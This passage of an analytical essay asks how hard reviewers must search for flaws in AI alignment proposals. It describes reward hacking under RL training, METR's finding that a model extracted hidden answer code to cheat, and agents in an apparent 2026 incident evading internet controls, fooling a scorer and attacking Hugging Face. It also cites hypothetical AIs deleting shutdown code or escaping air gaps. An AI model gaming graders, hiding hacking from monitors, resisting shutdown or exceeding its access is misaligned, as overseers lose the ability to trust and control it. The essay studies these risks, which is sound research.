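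The central claim of an alignment proposal is usually that training on a certain objective will produce a system that does what its developers intend. This can be false even if nobody attacks the system. In Christiano's camera example, the AI's own search for highly rated plans leads to tampering with the footage, without any outsider's involvement. A red team that considered only thieves and malicious users could do years of competent work and still approve that proposal.

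Attack-potential points don't count the number of trials, which is what makes training dangerous. A two-month training run on bespoke equipment would score 7 for time and 7 for equipment. It uses no human expertise, needs no secret documents and has unlimited access to the model, so it would score nothing else. Its total of 14 is well below the lone expert's score with a laptop.

Resistance to outsiders also doesn't show that a trained system won't look for loopholes itself. A model could refuse every malicious request and still exploit a gap in its instructions when that helps it complete a task.

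Both schemes have stated limits. Common Criteria evaluators check whether a product implements its encryption correctly, but their vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself, so a product with a broken algorithm can pass and still be insecure. The objective in an alignment proposal is similar to that algorithm, and a review modelled on product certification could easily leave it unexamined. RAND's scheme covers only the theft or copying of weights, not misuse through a model's normal interface.

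### Attackers who use AI

Even where the adversary is human, the amount of searching it can do keeps changing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The clearest evidence so far is the number of software vulnerabilities being patched. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, and that large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, but the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months rather than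 years.

AI also doesn't seem to have given attackers new kinds of attack yet. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents, but only for existing types of attack. This suggests that AI has mainly raised the budget ratio and has not yet let attackers exploit flaws that human reviewers couldn't find.

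That evidence is limited, though. Most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, so attackers have had little need for anything new. The review also covers only the year to the end of August 2026, as ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) notes. The NCSC followed it in December with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

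Better tools can lower an attack's rating even if the product doesn't change. Schneier writes that automated exploitation gives unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. Suppose an attack once took an expert three months with specialised equipment, which scores 20, or High. If a proficient person with an AI model can do it in two weeks, it scores 9, or Basic. A product certified as resistant to Moderate attackers would now fail at every level.

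The number of targets an attack can reach also matters. In its slides, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, calls the scaling of attacks catastrophic and treats remote attacks on connected devices as a much greater concern than physical ones. A weakness in a widely used AI model would allow remote attacks, since one person could find it and many others could use it.

Defenders get the same tools as attackers. Schneier thinks automated bug-finding is more valuable to defenders, because patching a flaw removes it permanently. The UK NCSC's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to search government code, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the project's pilot found hundreds of potential issues. If reviewers and attackers both become ten times as fast, the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

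But a new model can't speed up a review that has already finished. If the ten specialists stop work and a new model then makes the OC3 group ten times as fast, the worst-case risk rises from about 6% to 35%. Reviewers who match human attackers should therefore state which AI models they assume those attackers have and reopen the review when a much more capable one is released.

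## The case for matching the optimization pressure of training

Developers have to train an AI system before any outsider can attack it, and the training run already works as a search for flaws in the objective. An alignment proposal is mainly a claim about what such a run will produce, so there is a good case for asking reviewers to search as hard as the run does.

### Training as a search

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Then the model tries again. Each attempt is an *episode*, or rollout. The grader may be a set of software tests, another language model that applies written criteria, or a *reward model* trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each is a proxy for what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a gap between the proxy and the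 real aim.

One lucky attempt can have a large effect on training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is weighted by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so 15 honest attempts score 0, while a sixteenth exploits a bug in the tests and scores 1. The exploit gets a weight of +3.9 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. If half the attempts had scored 1, the exploit would have got a weight of only +1, the same as an honest success.

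Many training schemes also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty has a known form, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, restates:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here π₀(*y*) is the original probability of behaviour *y*, *r*(*y*) is its score, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If an exploit scores Δ more than everything else the model does, its odds grow by a factor of e^(Δ/*β*). An exploit with an original probability of one in a million reaches even odds when Δ/*β* is 13.8. If the original probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the exploit's score. Real training only approximates this solution, because it can't reinforce an exploit until the model has tried it.

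### Counting episodes

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an exploit appears once in a million episodes and the training run lasts 100 million episodes. Even if the exploit never became more common, it would appear about 100 times. Each appearance earns a high score and makes the next more likely, so the total could be far higher. Reviewers who read 5,000 transcripts from the untrained model would have a 0.5% chance of seeing the exploit, and they would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance.

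The budget ratio here is 20,000, which gives a worst-case risk of more than 99.9% in the two-searcher model. But that figure assumes reviewers can only read transcripts at random, and someone who reads the grader's code might spot the bug in an afternoon.

Reviewers can also use a training run to search for exploits. If an exploit increases reward, training makes it common, and once half of all episodes use it, ten transcripts have a 99.9% chance of showing it at least once. Reviewers who read transcripts after a run can therefore find exploits they had almost no chance of seeing beforehand, provided they recognise them.

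### How far selection moves a model

The number of episodes measures how much a run has searched. Researchers measure how far the search has moved the model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output of the optimized model, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, then average over outputs. The result is in nats if they use natural logarithms.

The easiest case to analyse is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This changes nothing inside the model, but it applies the same kind of pressure as training. Let *u* be the share of the model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the probability density is *nu*^(*n*−1), and the divergence is the average of its logarithm.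 Since the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, this gives

ln *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 1,000, the result is about 5.9 nats, so selection typically makes the chosen answers about 370 times more likely.

Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if every answer has its own score and the scores follow a continuous distribution. If the model has only finitely many possible answers, the formula is an upper bound. Researchers often treated it as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) corrected them in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two equally likely answers. The true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000 and keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer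 has a probability above one in a billion, the error at *n* = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

KL divergence also limits how much the score can improve. Mroueh proves that if the original model's scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's, the average score can rise by at most √(2KL) standard deviations, whichever algorithm the developers use. For best-of-1,000, the limit is about 3.4 standard deviations.

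But divergence is a poor substitute for a search budget. Raising *n* from a thousand to a million takes a thousand times as many samples but adds only 6.9 nats. Two models can also diverge by the same amount and behave very differently. Best-of-1,000 would find the one-in-a-million exploit in about 0.1% of cases, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. A trained model that used the exploit half the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would have a divergence of only 6.2 nats.

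### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this pressure are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked what happened to the gold score. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score changed by

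- *d*(*α* − *βd*) under best-of-*n*, and
- *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) under reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each setting (this *β* is unrelated to the drift penalty above).

In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score loses all its improvement at four times the peak divergence under best-of-*n*, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

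Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve performance and to degrade it, so Gao and colleagues warned against using divergence to compare different optimizers.

Later work extended the curves to methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The gold score in that work was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so it was itself a proxy.

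Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. The divergence of best-of-*n* grows with the logarithm of *n*, so developers need at least about ten times as many comparisons to select from ten times as many answers.

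Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, √log *M* explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score. With noisy labels it explained about 95–96%, and for the smallest proxy plain log *M* fitted slightly better. Both forms grow slowly, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

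These results mean that a grader can pass every check on ordinary answers and still fail under stronger selection. Reviewers of an objective should therefore state how much optimization their review covers.

### Reward hacking in recent training runs

In 2025 several groups reported that models trained against language-model judges had learned to pad their answers, praise themselves or adopt a flattering tone. Such reports are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true quality of the answers and a judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these problems by introducing known biases. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature (particular words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise). They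 trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of healthcare tasks, with one bias at a time.

Hacking took over in six of the eight settings, at training steps ranging from 68 to 478. The biased score kept rising while the normal one stalled or fell. On a separate instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the three that hacked scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

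The timing of hacking seemed to depend on whether the planted feature tended to appear in successful answers. The researchers compared the odds of seeing the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers from before any hacking began. In the instruction-following runs with odds ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively. In the healthcare runs, too, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Training may strengthen a feature that accompanies successful answers before anything else favors its use, though the evidence comes from only six runs.

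*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports far more data, from 325 runs on coding problems totalling more than 19.3 million episodes. The runs used models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and two known loopholes. The paper defines onset as the first step at which the model hacked in at least half the episodes. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier with more attempts per task and when easy tasks came before hard ones. It also depended on the learning rate and varied between repeats of the same run. An exploit's initial frequency therefore gives reviewers only a rough idea of when onset will occur.

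METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, also found evidence of this behaviour in a leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

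| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

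METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating back to particular training episodes. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The result fits the idea that training rewarded exploits, but it is weaker evidence for this than the two controlled experiments. It does show how much exploits can affect a grader's reading, since the same attempts gave an estimate more than 20 times as long when cheating counted as success.

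### A budget that reviewers can count

Developers know how many episodes their training run will have, how many attempts it will make at each task and how much computing power it will use, whereas nobody outside an intelligence agency knows how many hours the agency would spend on an attack. Reviewers can ask developers for their numbers and report their own search as a fraction of them. They can also run the same optimizer at a smaller scale, which removes much of the guesswork about skill because both searches then use the same algorithm.

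Small runs seem to predict some features of larger ones. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator, SimHack, to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight unseen set-ups with the 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies widely between runs. The researchers also used the simulator to find a task order that let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over. In a smaller comparison, Gao and colleagues similarly found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited a reward model to almost the same degree.

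In SimHack, the researchers already knew the loopholes and had detectors for them, an advantage that reviewers of a new proposal would lack. SimHack predicts when a known exploit will take over, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

A pilot run can find unknown exploits only by sampling them. With 1% of the full run's episodes, the budget ratio is 100 and the worst-case risk is 94.5%. In the earlier illustration, a pilot of one million episodes has a 63% chance of trying the exploit at least once, and one appearance may not be enough for training to amplify it. Holding the worst-case risk to 1% would require a pilot 36 times as large as the full run, which no developer is likely to pay for.

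Reviewers can make up some of the difference by making exploits more common in the pilot. If telling the model to look for loopholes makes the exploit 100 times as frequent, a million episodes will contain about 100 examples. That matches the full run's initial rate of discovery with 1% of the episodes. Reviewers can also choose hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed and a single exploit gets a large weight. But these methods help only with exploits that the instructions or tasks bring out.

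Reviewers also need to be careful about testing a grader on the run's latest outputs, because training removes some of the failures needed for the test. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics, where an answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%. Meanwhile, the rate at which a format checker ranked a successful answer above a failed one fell from 92% to 51%, about chance. The checker could still recognise badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but very few were left, and it couldn't tell which well-formatted answers were wrong. Reviewers who replaced the checker because of that score could end up with a worse one. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping examples of the old failures and testing the checker on those.

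*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about *unhackable* proxies. A proxy is unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise its score while lowering the true score. If the set of possible policies includes every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it rates all policies the same or ranks them exactly as the true objective does. So an imperfect but useful objective will have an exploit somewhere, and the important question is whether the run reaches it.

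The second theorem is that, under a mild condition, any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective. This offers some hope, because a training run passes through finitely many policies. But reviewers don't know in advance which policies those will be, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developers' own proxy is useful and unhackable.

### What the run leaves unsearched

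Training exploits only what it samples and rewards. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the grader was biased throughout, but the model never learned to exploit the bias. The researchers suggest that the rewarded feature was too rare in those tasks and that a longer run might have found it. If so, reviewers who relied on these runs would have passed two graders with known flaws.

Some failures earn no reward, so searching for high scores will not favour them. One example is the coding models that inserted security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Episodes set in other years provided no reward signal to strengthen or remove that behaviour. A pilot run tests whether the objective rewards bad behaviour during training, but not how the model will behave on inputs that training never included.

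Clean transcripts can mislead as well. Developers sometimes add a monitor that lowers the score when it detects hacking. Training then favors exploits that the monitor misses over ones it catches. Deng and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, warn that models may learn to disguise their hacking as a result. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest keeping monitors out of the training signal. Reviewers who plan to read transcripts after a pilot should check that nothing in the pilot rewarded the model for fooling a reader like them.

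A matched review soon goes out of date because the next training run is usually larger. If reviewers match a run of 100 million episodes and the developers then train for a billion, the budget ratio rises from 1 to 10. New tasks also bring new loopholes. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. A developer could reasonably treat a matched review as clearance for one run and ask for another whenever the number of episodes, the tasks or the grader changes substantially.

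The most serious objection is that the trained model may have learned to look for loopholes in general, and could then find exploits in places that no training episode covered. The number of episodes would then be a poor measure of its search. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

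## The case for matching a future model

A model that has learned to look for loopholes can keep looking for them after training ends, in its instructions, its monitors and the computers it runs on. Some researchers therefore think reviewers should match the search effort of a later, more capable system that understands its own situation and looks for ways around whatever constrains it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of this view. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to write about alignment. He set out much of the view in articles for Arbital, a website of explanatory writing.

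### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers often deal with bad behaviour by forbidding it, one kind at a time. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines a system whose criterion ranks some plan *X* highest. The developers dislike *X* and add a penalty *P* meant to cover everything like it. The system then takes the best plan left, which may well be *X′*, the plan most similar to *X* that doesn't trigger *P*. A later forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, points out that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, since the system was attempting it, and that similar behaviours are likely to score well for the same reasons.

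Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that aims at human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. After an upgrade it starts planning to give people heroin, so the developers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it considers inventing a new one. Once they have ruled out forcing drugs on people, it thinks of building a separate machine to do it, then of paying humans to do it, then of advertising voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goals, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

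During the quiet periods in this story, the developers looked for problems and got null results. They were right that the current system was safe, but this didn't hold for the next version because it could find more plans.

Yudkowsky expects this only if three conditions hold. The system must choose plans by their consequences, or run some other search in which a neighbour of the blocked plan can meet the same criterion. The space of plans must be too rich for people to check completely. The developers must also be unable to say exactly what they value in it. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, since anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that none is a near-substitute for the centre, so an exhaustion-based stopping rule works there. Chess is too large to check that way, but it fails the third condition because programmers can state exactly which final positions count as a win.

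Training can meet the first condition even if the trained model never plans anything, because training tends to favour whatever reward hacking a monitor misses. This is an instance of the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

### Patch resistance

Some difficulties come back in a new form after almost every simple fix. Yudkowsky calls them *patch-resistant* in Arbital's *Patch resistance* and gives two main causes.

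Nearly any goal gives a system a reason to keep operating. In one example, developers write a shutdown function into an AI's code, and the AI deletes it. When they penalise deletion, the AI lets itself be shut down but arranges to restart. When they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds a second system to pursue its goal while it is off. Each patch blocks one method, but the AI still has a reason to find another.

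The other cause is that human values are complicated, so the outcome that best fits a simple description of them will probably be one that people don't want. Yudkowsky compares this with "poisonous", which is a single word to a person, although an exact description of which molecules are safe to eat would be enormously complicated. A few examples of bad outcomes cover few of the ways an outcome can be bad, even though they may seem enough to convey the idea.

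Yudkowsky says explicitly that "patch-resistant" doesn't mean "unsolvable", and he gives a precedent from the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which can also set it off. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic kept adding special cases without ever finishing. Causal models later handled such inferences compactly, because they represent how the alarm, the burglar and the earthquake are connected.

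The precedent also suggests that how much a null result should reassure reviewers depends on how the builder fixed earlier failures. If the builder fixed twenty failures with twenty narrow exceptions, finding nothing afterward should reassure reviewers less than if one change had removed the cause of all twenty, even if they searched for just as many hours. Yudkowsky warns that whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

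A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul accepted most of this but doubted that it applied to serious proposals. Paul thought it looked "totally doomed" to maximise an explicit goal while excluding some bad solutions with a makeshift penalty, so he expected reasonable researchers to be working on something else. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options, which he thought they would. He took Paul's counterexample to be agents that choose actions by whether an overseer would approve, and he bet that these would also turn out to maximise something once someone spelled out the design.

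In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept any method that gave good reason to believe a powerful, useful system would not kill literally everyone, which is a lower standard than proof. He objects that patching until nothing looks wrong doesn't meet even that standard.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to human review, these ideas give the *superhuman-search argument*:

1. A future system will search for ways around its constraints.
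2. It will search more than the reviewers did, or better.
3. The proposal still has flaws after the review.
4. One flaw is enough.

Therefore, a null result from human reviewers gives little assurance.

Premise 4 is the attacker's advantage in Anderson's example of the million bugs. This advantage is weaker where developers monitor the system, since the system may then also need a flaw in the monitoring.

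We can't assume premise 3, because the review was meant to test it. If the reviewers find no flaws, that is evidence against premise 3, except where it concerns flaws they couldn't have found. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what "more, or better" means in premise 2.

### Premise 1 and the attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides unusually detailed evidence that models search their own situation for loopholes. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a given vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, got around the controls that kept them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

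Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

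Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers. But they believed the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly, so they put much of their effort into fooling the scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

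The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

This is good evidence for part of premise 1. The benchmark asked the agents to break into particular programs, but they looked for weaknesses in the evaluation instead. They reasoned about how it would grade them, partly from the benchmark's published paper, and some joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. Such a search doesn't seem to require hostility. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A commenter on another investigator's essay for Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was just trying very hard to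 complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This would be enough to meet Yudkowsky's first condition.

But the incident can't show how often future systems will search like this, because the conditions were unusual. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents were running under reduced safeguards on a test of hacking, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the message board, a small minority of those launched, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, a Brazilian report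 from November 2026, repeats METR's figures and cautions that measuring failures of this kind does not yield a rate for future catastrophes.

The grading may also have encouraged the cheating. In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, described an analysis of the test by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason it cheated. If so, developers could remove part of the motive by changing the grading.

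The same article describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. Financiarul is a third-hand source for this, but the result supports the worry that a model rewarded for exploits can develop a general habit of looking for them.

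This shows that one company's training did not prevent a search, but it doesn't mean every capable system will search. Some people reply that a well-designed system would never start a search.

### A larger search of the same ground

On one reading of premise 2, the future system looks for the same flaws as the reviewers and just does more searching, because it is faster, runs in many copies or never has to stop. The budget ratio is then very large but finite.

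In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Suppose all of them looked for flaws in one proposal. Ten reviewers working for six months put in about 9,600 hours, which the agents would match in about 19 minutes.

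If an agent-hour were worth as much as a reviewer-hour, one day of this would give the agents 75 times the reviewers' budget, and the worst-case risk in the two-searcher model would be about 93%. To hold that risk to 1%, the reviewers would need 36 times the agents' budget, or about 2,700 teams of the same size working for the same six months.

The comparison probably overstates the agents' search. An agent-hour may be worth much less than an hour of an expert's time, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. As a crude estimate, Kaur's correction for similar prompts implies that 30,000 agents would count for about ten independent searchers if the correlation between their results were only 0.1. But agents can divide the work. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, and METR found that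 the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

A monitor also limited where Anthropic's agents could look. It screened every action before the agent carried it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A system that has to avoid such a monitor can't openly use its whole budget for searching.

Even at a ratio of 75, the human review still has some value. If the reviewers spend 9,600 hours and the agents search for one day, the flaws that the reviewers would probably miss and the agents would probably find are those that would take the reviewers an average of about 14,000 to one million hours to find. If the agents searched for six months instead, the upper limit would rise to about 190 million hours.

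The added risk depends on how many flaws lie in that range, which nobody has measured for alignment proposals. If flaws were equally common at every order of magnitude of difficulty, a tenfold increase in the agents' budget would add only one order of magnitude to the range, so the risk would grow much more slowly than the budget ratio. Relying on this would be risky, because almost all of the million bugs in Anderson's product were about equally hard to find.

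On this reading, an effort-bounded rule still makes sense, but the bound has to be far higher than people can reach by themselves. Reviewers would need AI systems to do much of the searching, or a way to make each hour of their own search far more productive.

### Flaws that reviewers would never find

On the other reading, the system finds flaws that the reviewers can't. Yudkowsky (2015) draws a related distinction in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is uncontainable for us in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, though the novice can still be sure that it won't knock the board over. An agent is uncontainable in a stronger sense if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

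The usual illustration is an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of moving it somewhere colder or running a stream through it. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, that person would have had no reason to expect it to work, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity drives a motor. They would have needed to learn some physics, since ten more years of thinking about houses would not have helped much.

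The happiness example contains flaws of both kinds. Anyone reviewing a ban on heroin could have thought of cocaine, or of paying someone else to hand out the drug. A drug that depends on undiscovered biology is much harder to anticipate, at least in detail.

The number of such flaws probably varies by domain. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that nobody, however intelligent, could use them to turn lead into gold. People know much less about human psychology, and many successful manipulations came as a surprise. An alignment proposal usually has both well-understood and poorly understood parts. Reviewers can read its objective line by line, but it also depends on human raters, a trained network that nobody fully understands, and a world that the system may come to understand better than the reviewers do. Christiano's camera example, in *My research methodology*,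 depends on such a gap in understanding.

The July incident doesn't show whether people would have thought of the agents' methods. Investigators could follow the methods afterwards, which is consistent with a large search over familiar kinds of weakness. But people can understand things they wouldn't have thought of, such as an air conditioner, once someone has explained them. Better evidence comes from stronger searchers that examine things people have already reviewed.

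The two readings rely on different versions of the premises.

| | Larger search | Flaws out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: it searches | The search must be long or run in many copies | A short search may be enough |
| Premise 2: more, or better | More hours, copies or speed | Knowledge or concepts the reviewers lack |
| Premise 3: flaws remain | Some flaw is too hard for the reviewers and easy enough for the system | Some flaw would escape the reviewers however long they looked |
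| Premise 4: one is enough | Needed, and more likely to matter when there are many flaws | Needed for at least one flaw that is out of reach |
| An effort-bounded rule | Can work with a large enough budget | Can't cover these flaws with any budget |

A proposal may have either kind of flaw, so reviewers don't have to assume that only one kind is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that before the review there is a 20% chance that the proposal has a flaw within the reviewers' reach, a 10% chance that it has one out of reach, and a 70% chance that it has none. Suppose also that the reviewers would find a flaw within reach nine times in ten. Finding nothing would then roughly halve the chance of a flaw, from 30% to about 15%.

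Further searching would barely lower the chance of a flaw, though. Even with unlimited time, the same reviewers could not get it below 12.5%, because any remaining flaws would be ones they cannot find. To get lower, they would have to learn something that lets them find such flaws, show by argument that there are none, or make sure that the system never searches for them.

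## Two alternatives to matching: preventing the hostile search, or proving a property

Some researchers think reviewers shouldn't try to match the adversary's search effort. Reviewers could instead ask for a system that never looks for loopholes, or for an argument that a certain kind of failure won't happen. Either could help with flaws that the red team can't find.

### A search that should not be running

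Yudkowsky responds to his own argument by proposing the *Non-Adversarial Principle* rather than larger red teams. Under this principle, developers design an AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, developers should first make the AI want the switch to exist, and then guard it. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should start by building one that wouldn't do anything online even if it got a connection.

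The principle treats an AI as a collection of searches for strategies. Developers who rely on disconnecting the computer are again betting that a search will find nothing, in this case a search for a way online, and the AI may consider kinds of strategy they never imagined. For instance, a disconnected computer might send out mobile phone signals by timing its use of memory. The article adds that this example no longer counts as unexpected, since people thought of it, and the same is true of any other attack they can list.

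Developers should still disconnect the computer as a fallback. Nuclear power plants have containment shells in case the core melts, but their operators still work to prevent meltdowns. If an AI tries to escape, its developers should be very surprised and find out which assumption was wrong, even if the attempt failed.

Counting attempts as failures also gives reviewers more to detect. Suppose a flawed system tries to get around a safeguard in one test episode in 100 but succeeds in only one in 10,000, while a sound system never tries. After 300 episodes without a successful bypass, the likelihood ratio of flawed to sound is 0.97, so the reviewers learn almost nothing. After 300 episodes without an attempt, it is 0.05. Counting attempts works only if reviewers can recognise them, and a system that hides its intentions could prevent that.

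### The omnipotence test

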